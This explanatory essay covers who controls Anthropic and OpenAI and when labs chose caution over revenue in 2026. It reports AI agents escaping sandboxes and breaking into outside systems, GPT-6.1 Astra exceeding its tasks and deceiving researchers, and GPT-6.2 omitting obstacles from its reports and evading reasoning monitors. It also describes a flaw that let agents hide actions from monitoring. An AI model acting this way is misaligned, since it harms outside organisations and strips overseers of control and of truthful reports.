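OpenAI's planned stock market listing could alter these arrangements. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N shares and the committee's contract will survive it. The memorandum makes no exception for a listing, so if the listing's terms required the nonprofit to give up its power to appoint directors, the attorneys general would have 21 days' warning and could try to stop it in court.

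## Who can overrule whom at Anthropic since its listing?

Anthropic's shareholders cannot overrule its seven founders, and the founders cannot on their own overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its directors. It is less clear whether the founders could overrule the trust with employees' help, which would matter most if the founders were the ones who wanted to develop AI faster.

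Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, before any other company whose main business is frontier AI. The public offering was the largest in history. Together with a private sale to suppliers, it came to more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The shares closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price. Anthropic was then worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including staff options and similar rights, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

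In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Perhaps some did, but Anthropic still sold more shares than planned, at a price above its target range of $70 to $78.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate the right to vote from the right to profit. The table is based on NDTV Profit, with some details of Classes E and N from thezvi.

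| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Does it earn anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff and others | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the founders control (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
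| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |

While the founders' Class F share exists, Class A can never have more than 49.9 percent of the vote on general matters, which include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The Class F share has no fixed number of votes, and its total rises when Anthropic issues more Class A shares. If Class A has 10 billion votes, for example, Class F has about 10.04 billion.

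The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's personal holding at 1.6 percent of the total vote, or about 11 percent for all seven. If they all vote the same way, they have roughly 61 percent of the vote.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, does not control the Class F share by himself. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and any four can normally decide how it votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out, although some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share generally votes in proportion to the Class A votes, so public shareholders could decide the outcome. This would require a founder to abstain or leave, because seven people voting yes or no cannot tie.

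The founders' Class F share was not in the first draft of the prospectus, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a corporate lawyer's newsletter that compared all seven drafts. In that draft, the main protection against shareholders was the trust's power to elect most of the board. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* relayed a report by The Information that the later version resembles the founders' arrangement at the data company Palantir.

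### Early doubts about the trust

Anthropic created the trust in 2023 to help it balance investors' interests against its mission. Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health, chairs it. The trustees also include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

Soon after OpenAI's crisis, Kantrowitz (2023) asked in *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)* whether people could trust a structure in which a trust would eventually pick most of the board. In May 2024, TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* questioned whether the structure could withstand pressure from companies the size of Amazon and Google. They had provided most of the $7 billion Anthropic had raised in a year, and Anthropic would need more. Critics also feared that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers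 without the trustees' consent, in which case a hostile investor could try to buy that majority.

The share classes deal with part of this problem. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry no general votes. If they sell them to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A, whose holders cannot outvote the founders. But Amazon and Google can still influence Anthropic as suppliers, and the share classes don't make the trustees more willing to use their power.

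### Investors want speed and the founders refuse

Suppose the founders postpone a valuable model by six months for more testing, and the share price falls by a third. An investment fund asks shareholders to vote for immediate release. Even if every Class A shareholder other than the founders supports the proposal, it gets only about 39 percent of the vote.

The fund could instead nominate its own directors. The trust elects four of the seven, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The fund could therefore compete only for the other three seats, and the founders' votes would decide those too. Even if the fund won all three, its directors could not outvote the trust's four.

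The kind of takeover bid that Hart and Zingales feared would fail for the same reason unless the founders agreed to it. A bidder who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9 percent of the general votes. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

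The fund would also have a weak case in court, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and has told investors that it might put its mission ahead of their returns. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes a draft prospectus that warned of decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". NDTV Profit adds that Anthropic may delay or abandon opportunities in pursuit of its mission. Investors who bought shares after these warnings would find it hard to argue that the company had misled them about its priorities.

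Investors who object to a delay could still sell their shares and push the price down. But funds that track stock market indexes hold a company because it is in the index, so they would not sell in protest. *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Intropic that such funds will buy up to 30 percent of the shares on offer by the end of 2026.

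Lenders may eventually have more influence than shareholders. Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic would like to use debt at some point and hopes for an investment-grade credit rating. A lender can write conditions into a loan, and the founders' 50.1 percent would not release the company from them. Anthropic's notes with Broadcom already include such a condition, a higher interest rate if revenue falls short.

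### The founders want speed and the trust refuses

Suppose a rival releases a better model, and the founders want to respond before finishing their safety tests. The trustees think this is reckless, but they have no vote on releases and cannot give orders to staff. According to Libnanews' account of the final prospectus, the trust appoints directors and gives advice but does not set strategy in the board's place.

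The trust would therefore have to rely on the four directors it elects. If all four agreed with the trustees, they could outvote the other three and tell management to wait. If one of them sided with the founders, the trust could replace that director, but the company might already have released the model. So the trust has a better chance of winning a slow dispute, such as one over next year's training plans, than one over a launch next week.

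The founders could not use their Class F share to dismiss those four directors, because it carries no vote on the trust's seats. They would have to change or override the trust's powers. thezvi, who read the October version of the prospectus closely, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust can restrain the founders only while enough employees support it or stay neutral.

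The published accounts of the final prospectus do not settle the question. Libnanews confirms that the trust's share has its own conditions for amendment but does not explain who must agree. Thezvi's reading is plausible because Class E shares pay nothing, vote only on special matters and disappear when the founders' share does, so a say over the trust's powers may be one of their main purposes. It is unclear how large a majority the founders and employees would need, and whether they could reverse a single decision or would have to rewrite the trust's powers.

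Each employee's votes within Class E depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. That favours people who have shown some commitment to doing good, but not necessarily caution, since donors have their own reason to want a high share price. At OpenAI, staff could influence the dispute over Altman only by threatening to leave. If thezvi is right, Anthropic's staff could take the founders' side in a vote and keep their jobs.

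The trustees' expertise is another weakness. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. It is meant to include expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but its two best-known members come from global health and economics. They might hesitate to overrule seven AI specialists about the risks of a particular model.

Trustees without technical knowledge could appoint directors who have it. So far Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL. Narasimhan's experience is relevant because his company must show that a drug is safe before selling it. But neither man is an AI researcher, while OpenAI's equivalent committee includes some. OpenAI's committee can also halt a release, and reports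 on Anthropic's committee do not describe a similar right.

The founders also have some influence over who joins the board. Because the trust can elect most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that only independent directors may sit on its nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on that committee. The trust still has the final say over the four board seats it elects.

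### The trust wants to remove the chief executive

The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, but it can elect directors who will. It would first ask its four directors to vote him out. If they refused, it could remove them and elect four others, who would form a majority. The founders could not reinstate him through an ordinary shareholder vote, because the board chooses the chief executive. The dismissal would stand unless the founders and employees overruled the trust.

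On paper, then, Amodei is easier to remove than Musk is at SpaceX. The trustees also own no Anthropic shares that could lose value if he were dismissed.

The trust's directors can legally dismiss a popular chief executive, but his colleagues can leave with him. The directors would then face much the same problem as OpenAI's board did in 2023, despite the general counsel's assurance that it could not arise at Anthropic. The other founders include the heads of computing, science and interpretability research (the study of how AI models work internally). If several of them resigned, many of their staff might follow.

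A careful trust would find a successor and make sure senior staff would accept the change before it acted. The most obvious internal candidates are the other founders, who have worked with Amodei for years. One of them is his sister, who also chairs the board. The trust might need to persuade at least some founders before it could remove him without putting the company at risk. This would be much easier if the founders had already lost confidence in him.

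### When does founder control end?

The founders' extra votes have no expiry date. According to Libnanews, they start to lapse only when fewer than three founders have been eligible for 90 days in a row. Anthropic then takes back the Class F share without paying for it after another 450 days, or about a year and a half in total. Other events, including the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

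The eligibility rule seems to depend partly on ownership. In September The Information reported that founder control would last as long as at least three founders kept a minimum number of shares. Five of the seven would therefore have to leave, die or otherwise lose eligibility before the countdown began. If only three remained eligible and the ordinary majority rule still applied, two of them could decide how 50.1 percent of the votes were cast.

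Once the Class F share is gone, Class A shareholders will elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. KSL reports that the board will then be divided into three groups serving three-year terms, with only one group up for election each year, so shareholders will still be unable to replace the board quickly. The trust will keep its majority, and it may become harder to overrule because the employees' Class E shares will expire at the same time as the Class F share.

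Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust ceases to exist. Even if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, though those provisions leave them wide discretion.

### Seven founders in place of shareholders

This structure is a considerable achievement for anyone worried that shareholders will force labs to hurry. Anthropic strengthened its protection against shareholders just before the largest share sale in history, and investors still bought the shares. Roose had expected legal protections to give way as the sums of money grew. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted that the founders and the trust would hold power no matter who bought the most stock. Amodei said at the listing that a stronger financial position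 "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

The objection is that the public now has to take this resolve largely on trust. Because the founders control 50.1 percent of the vote, other shareholders cannot force them to be careful, just as they cannot force them to hurry. The founders have worked together for many years, which probably makes Founder LLC more stable but also makes it less likely that four of them would vote against Amodei.

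The founders also have a financial interest in the share price. Reuters calculated that together they owned about 10 percent of Anthropic, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. A 10 percent fall in the share price would cost each of them about $2 billion, of which roughly $400 million would be their own money after their charitable pledges. They cannot avoid a fall by selling most of their remaining shares immediately, because restrictions on founders' sales last up to a year, with some earlier releases.

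It is hard to know how much the share price influences the seven people who control Anthropic, and its influence could fade. Their control does not shrink in proportion to the shares they sell, so they could reduce their exposure to the share price and keep their power, as long as enough of them stayed above the minimum holding. That would weaken one motive for hurrying, but it would also leave them in charge of a company in which they owned much less.

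The founders may want to move quickly for reasons unrelated to their shares. On thezvi's reading, the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and rejects slowing down unilaterally. It also presents using AI to build better AI as the core of the business plan, and claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If the founders believe that, they have a strong reason to hurry even without shareholder pressure.

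## When caution cost money, which prevailed?

Anthropic's founders have the votes to slow their company down, and OpenAI's safety committee has the authority to hold back a model. But when caution conflicted with money or the fear of rivals between 2023 and early 2026, the labs usually set caution aside. OpenAI and Anthropic weakened or abandoned promises that would have kept costing them money for years. In 2026 both labs, and Meta, also held back training or products. Most of these delays were short, and most came after the labs' own AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into other organisations' computers.

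| Case | Promise or plan | What happened | Who decided | Known cost of caution | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety computing, 2023–24 | 20% of its computing power at the time, over four years | Team reportedly got far less | OpenAI's leaders | Chips for products and new models | Leaders had lost faith in the team |
| OpenAI's testing, 2024–25 | Thorough tests before release | Days or a week, reportedly | OpenAI's leaders | Later launches | Automation saved time |
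| OpenAI's safety policy, April 2025 | Fixed safeguards | OpenAI may relax them if a rival is careless | OpenAI | Unknown | Strict rules may achieve little alone |
| Anthropic's safety policy, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Anthropic dropped the promise | Anthropic | Unknown | A lone pause may achieve little |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A model ready for use | Access for selected organisations only | Anthropic | Lost sales, amount unknown | Too few chips to serve everyone |
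| OpenAI's August halt, 2026 | Uninterrupted training | Two weeks' halt, longer for some work | OpenAI's executives | "Great cost", no figure | Insecure systems, legal exposure |
| Anthropic's training environments, summer 2026 | Uninterrupted training | Several weeks' suspension of the riskier ones | Anthropic | Unknown | Insecure systems, legal exposure |
| OpenAI's September halt, 2026 | Uninterrupted training | Training resumed on 1 October | OpenAI's executives | One abandoned model | Insecure systems, legal exposure |
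| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release in October 2026 | OpenAI cancelled it and released GPT-6.2 in November | OpenAI's executives, committee's role unknown | A few weeks' delay | A poor product |
| Meta's Muse | Earlier launch, date unknown | Several months' delay | Meta | Unknown | Users' trust, liability |
| OpenAI's listing | Possible in 2026 | Now expected in 2027 | Altman announced it | Investors wait longer to sell | Weak market, a hard start to the year |

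No shareholder or trustee is known to have forced any of these decisions. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified that the committee obtained two delays, but he did not publicly connect them with any case in the table.

### Promises with a lasting cost

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that the team had never come close to getting that much and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests. Leike resigned that month, writing on X that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that "safety culture and processes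 have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team, and Altman conceded that the company had a lot more to do.

The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it was based on the computing power OpenAI had when it made the promise. If a lab pledged 20 of its 100 units and had 1,000 units four years later, it would still have to give safety research only 20 units, or 2 percent of its capacity. OpenAI's promise would have become easier to keep as the company grew, but chips were scarce in the first year after the pledge, and any that went to Leike's team could not train the next product. Office politics may also have played a part, since Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman probably left his team in a poor position to ask for favours.

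The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to test GPT-4o in a single week so that it could launch in May as planned. OpenAI presented the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that the date mattered for competitive reasons. The company denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch was stressful.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work quicker. This is partly fair, because a computer can run in hours a set of questions that would take people weeks. But automated tests mainly find what their designers thought to look for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

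The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it may relax its own requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other lab's. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause. But the clause makes it harder for anyone at OpenAI to argue for an expensive safeguard, because a colleague can now reply that the policy takes rivals' behavior into account.

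Anthropic made a bigger retreat. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recalled that promise when OpenAI faced a similar decision. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since February 2026, omits it. Semafor reported that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic is therefore no longer committed to pausing in a close race, when the temptation to hurry is greatest. It now publishes safety plans and risk reports instead.

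The case for the change is that a lab that stops alone loses influence and customers while less careful labs carry on. That argument is serious, but Anthropic could just as easily have made it in 2023. Since then, keeping the promise had become more expensive, because Anthropic's revenue had risen about twelvefold between 2024 and 2025 and its rivals had grown too. This is the pattern that Roose's claim about structures predicts, although it concerns a voluntary policy and not the trust or the share classes, which Anthropic kept. Anthropic was still willing to risk some revenue when it refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of Claude, but that dispute was about what customers may do with a model, not how fast Anthropic builds the next one.

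Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. Serving customers takes less than a third of the company's computing bill. If everything else counted as research, safety received a little over 4 percent of the total, or roughly $400 million a quarter at the third quarter's level of spending.

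This 6 percent is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 20 percent, because OpenAI promised a share of all the computing power it had at a particular date, while Anthropic measured a share of its research use in one week. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether that week was typical. Some safety work also needs skilled people more than chips. Anthropic's incentives are clearer in the draft prospectus, where it described safety work as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said that it had to divide limited funds between computing, expensive staff and safety. It did not say how much money went to safety.

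### What the labs held back in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to sell it to most of its customers. It gave access only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and defenders needed time to repair them. The decision came three months before the incidents that prompted most of the year's other delays, so it is better evidence of foresight than those delays are.

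The lost sales are hard to estimate. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled that quarter, so the restriction evidently didn't hurt it much. Because capacity was so short, the chips that would have run Mythos for the public could serve other paying customers. A lab with idle chips would have given up more revenue by making the same decision. Anthropic has since sold other powerful models under the name Fable, and OpenAI now compares its own results with theirs in its advertising.

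In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its agents had apparently been looking for the answers to their test. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that three of its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. Google and Meta also reported escapes.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI stopped the models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let individual jobs restart after a review. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. When OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold with no restart date, but the company restarted it ten days later. Many other jobs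 involving Astra, its most advanced model, had to wait until they could move to more secure systems, and OpenAI gave safety research priority.

OpenAI's products stayed on sale throughout. The company said it had "incurred great cost", but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives the only published figure, an estimate by outside experts that the computing used to investigate the attack cost $4 million to $15 million. That excludes the cost of the halt itself. Even the higher amount is about 0.01 percent of what OpenAI raised in March. New monitoring may cost more over time, because it adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the model activity it covers.

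OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required part of the slowdown. On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra might reach the Critical level of hacking ability and that it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, and Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading lab had committed itself to slowing one of its own models over such a risk. OpenAI kept its promise when doing so was inconvenient, at least briefly. It began releasing Astra 27 days after the announcement.

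But the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that judges whether its models pose catastrophic risks. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders in each field of risk reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems.

Anthropic's response to its own break-ins was similar. On 31 August it announced that it had suspended its riskier training environments, the simulations in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks, and had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability. The suspension had no visible effect on its release schedule. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Sonnet 5.5 six days later. It would be reluctant to interrupt that schedule because, according to its prospectus, new models drive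 customers' usage and usage drives revenue. Anthropic therefore regards a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as essential to staying at the frontier.

In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to reach the internet and query an outside chatbot. OpenAI halted training of all its most capable models and decided never to resume training that one. Abandoning it may have cost OpenAI more than anything else it did that month, but outsiders do not know how large the model was or whether OpenAI ever planned to sell it.

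The wider halt was short. OpenAI announced it in late September and resumed training on 1 October, after cutting off internet access and having teams of agents look for ways out. It disclosed the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had reported several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. A week may have been long enough to make training safe, but nobody independent had confirmed that when OpenAI disclosed the restart.

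Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a different sort of sacrifice, because OpenAI had planned to sell it within weeks. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company expected a major improvement, especially on tasks that a model handles without human help. But in internal tests, the model went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. OpenAI still had other new models to sell, since it had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation became public.

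The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. OpenAI had originally planned to release Astra in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an improved version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI advertised that the model outscored Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

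OpenAI's own test results raise doubts about how far it solved the problem. It had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported its work to users. GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting its work, a closely related fault. It was also better than GPT-6 at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The blogger thezvi argued in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that such tests become more misleading as models improve, so an unchanged score means that OpenAI is losing ground.

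GPT-6.2 may still be much better behaved than GPT-6.1, and OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. Without comparable results for the cancelled model, outsiders can't tell whether the replacement met OpenAI's original standard or OpenAI lowered the standard. In either case, the cancellation delayed the release by a few weeks.

Meta says its delay lasted longer. In September Zuckerberg said the company had held back Muse, its personal AI agent, for several months to work on safety and security. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar* (2026) reports that he said this while disagreeing with calls for a joint slowdown, and stressed that Meta had not asked anyone else to go first. Meta has published no original launch date, so his statement is the only evidence of how long the delay was. New products are also often delayed by months for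 ordinary reasons.

Zuckerberg also said there was little conflict between safety and money. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his reasoning that people will refuse to use agents that don't do what they ask, and that companies whose models cause harm face serious legal and financial consequences. If he is right about Muse, the delay served Meta's financial interests, so it isn't a case of caution prevailing over profit. His argument is more convincing for an assistant that deletes a user's files than for a model that helps a user attack a hospital, because the attacker is a satisfied customer and the harm falls on others.

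OpenAI's postponed listing may not count as a sacrifice. In June, OpenAI filed confidentially to go public. On 11 September, Altman said in an interview that "given everything happening with safety" it would be a bad moment to do so. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) called this the first on-record confirmation that the listing would not happen in 2026. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reported that Altman was happy to do the necessary safety work as a private company.

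Staying private means OpenAI has no daily share price to worry about during a difficult period for safety, which could make a costly halt easier. But it does not slow training, and OpenAI could still raise capital. By November it was doing so at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 47 percent more than in March. Existing investors, who had put in more than $180 billion over the years, lost the most because they must wait longer to sell, as Garfinkle (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*.

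### Would the labs have stopped anyway?

The break-ins explain much of the labs' caution. OpenAI's August and September halts and Anthropic's suspension all followed incidents in which the labs' own agents escaped. A company whose agents can escape has a practical reason to stop and repair its systems, whatever it thinks about the long-term dangers of AI. These halts were careful, but they do not show that the companies would have paid for a shutdown before an incident. Only the Mythos restriction clearly predates the summer's incidents. The slowing of Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI based it on a measured ability and a written rule, but applied that rule less than three weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face attack.

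Legal risk could also explain the same cases. Breaking into a computer can lead to lawsuits and prosecutions, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Australia's prime minister said the agents had entered a government health data portal. OpenAI stopped the work that causes intrusions and kept selling its existing products, as a lab worried mainly about legal risk would do.

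Concern for safety would also lead a lab to stop that work first, so the choice of what to halt doesn't show which of the two motives was behind it. The restart is slightly better evidence of OpenAI's priorities. OpenAI resumed training without waiting for METR and Redwood to verify the fixes to the flaws they had found, and a lab whose overriding aim was safety would probably have waited. But OpenAI might answer that its own tests were demanding and that every idle week helped less careful rivals.

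Liability and customers' complaints also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. The company was courting large businesses, which have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done, so an executive who cared only about revenue might have cancelled the model too. OpenAI's safety staff and its customers wanted the same thing that month, so the case does not show what OpenAI would do with a popular model that its safety staff feared.

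Financial weakness poorly explains the training halts, because idle chips still cost money and a company short of cash has every reason to release its next product quickly. It better explains the postponed listing. An index of American semiconductor shares had fallen 29 percent between 22 June and 29 July, and investors were worried about high interest rates. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* that Brockman, OpenAI's president, later described the first half of 2026 as particularly challenging because the company had struggled to win coding-agent customers from Anthropic. A listing would have required OpenAI to publish its accounts just after that period.

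Yet business was improving when Altman announced the delay. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew 20 percent between June and July, and 70 percent over the third quarter. But Altman could not have known in September how well Anthropic's listing would go, so a weak market may still have influenced him. Garfinkle suspected that executives can find it more comfortable to discuss future catastrophe than present concerns. Altman had both safety and financial reasons to wait, so he did not have to choose between them.

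Some critics see all of the labs' caution as salesmanship. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the labs' calls for caution seemed designed to win over investors before their listings, and that large labs could shut out smaller rivals by presenting themselves as the safest choice. This explanation fits the labs' speeches better than their decisions to halt work, because halting work had real costs and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra first became widely known through a Wall Street Journal report. But as far as anyone can tell, the costs were small enough that good publicity could have repaid them.

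None of this means that the executives were insincere. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* quoted Altman on the August halt as saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' abilities outstripped safety, and the company did act. But 2026 offers no case of a lab giving up a large and lasting amount of revenue for the sake of non-customers without the pressure of a recent accident. The restricted release of Mythos comes closest. OpenAI and Anthropic both made promises in 2023 that would have required sacrifices of that size, and neither promise survived intact.

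### Decisions that nobody announced

The table leaves out every decision that never became public, and there may be many of them. Meta's delay became known only because it helped Zuckerberg make an argument, and the two delays that OpenAI's committee requested came out only because its chair had to testify. Other labs may have postponed models for safety without saying so, perhaps because an announcement would have alarmed investors or revealed the labs' progress to rivals.

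Failures that never become public are probably even more common. The shortened tests became public because unhappy employees talked to journalists, and most employees don't. Some failures also leave no evidence to leak. If a researcher knows that her manager will refuse a three-month test, she may ask for two weeks, and the company's records will show that it granted her request in full.

These gaps bias the table towards the sacrifices that companies publicise, especially when they are trying to reassure customers or governments, and the broken promises that disappointed staff publicise. It omits the ordinary compromises in between, such as cutting a test from six weeks to four, though these may affect the pace of AI more than an occasional halt.

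The table also has much more information about OpenAI and Anthropic than about their competitors. Google reported that its agents had escaped during tests, but it is not known to have halted any training as a result. xAI does not appear in the table. Either lab may have carried on as before or paused without telling anyone.

Even for the announced cases, no lab has published what it would have earned without the delay. OpenAI had resumed its large training runs by October and was selling an improved Astra by mid-November. By then, the listing and the abandoned research model were the only things it had held back that year that had still not gone ahead. A lab can recover from such a short interruption without revealing how much it would have been willing to lose.

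## Do owners or rivals set the pace?

Competition between labs explains their hurry better than shareholder pressure does, although investors supply the money that lets so many labs compete. The main alternative to Roose's explanation is that labs hurry because other labs do, and would hurry under any owner.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expressed this view mathematically ten years before the crisis at OpenAI. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

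A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ/(en) is 1 or more. More teams and more enmity therefore make a disaster more likely. A higher µ makes it less likely, because a team then gains little from taking risks compared with being more capable.

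They also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader cuts its safety until the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting its own further. A leader that is only slightly ahead therefore has to take large risks to stay ahead, while one whose lead is greater than e can maintain complete safety.

### Two labs, with numbers

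Suppose there are two labs, neither knows how capable it is, and both µ and e are 1. A lab's payoff is then its chance of finishing first with a safe system. The figures in the table follow from the model.

| Safety at lab A | Safety at lab B | A wins safely | B wins safely | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

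If A cuts its safety from 1 to 0.8 and B does not, A can beat a rival that is up to 0.2 ahead in capability, so it finishes first 68 percent of the time. Its win is safe 80 percent of the time, which gives it a 54 percent chance of a safe win. B's chance of a safe win falls to 32 percent, and B can raise it to 40 percent by making the same cut. Each lab then has a reason to cut a little more, until both reach 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five labs the risk would be 80 percent.

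A promise by one lab doesn't stop this. If A commits to complete safety, B still gains by cutting safety, and A is worse off than if it had cut too. But both labs would do better under a rule that bound them both, because each would have a 50 percent chance of a safe win instead of 25 percent.

Who owns the labs could matter a great deal, even though the model has no shareholders and so seems to support the view that any owner would hurry. Ownership can affect enmity (e). An investor with shares in only one lab gets little if the other wins, while a charity that serves all of humanity should care much less who builds a safe system. If a change in ownership reached both labs in the example and brought e to 0.5 for each, neither would gain by cutting safety. Microsoft, which has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, should mind less than most investors which of the two comes first. But a founder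 who distrusts his rivals may have a high e without owning any shares.

The least realistic assumption is that the winner takes everything. Labs release new models every few weeks, and the lab in second place still has customers. Losing one round therefore matters much less, unless self-improving AI gives the leader a permanent lead.

### Cases that separate the two explanations

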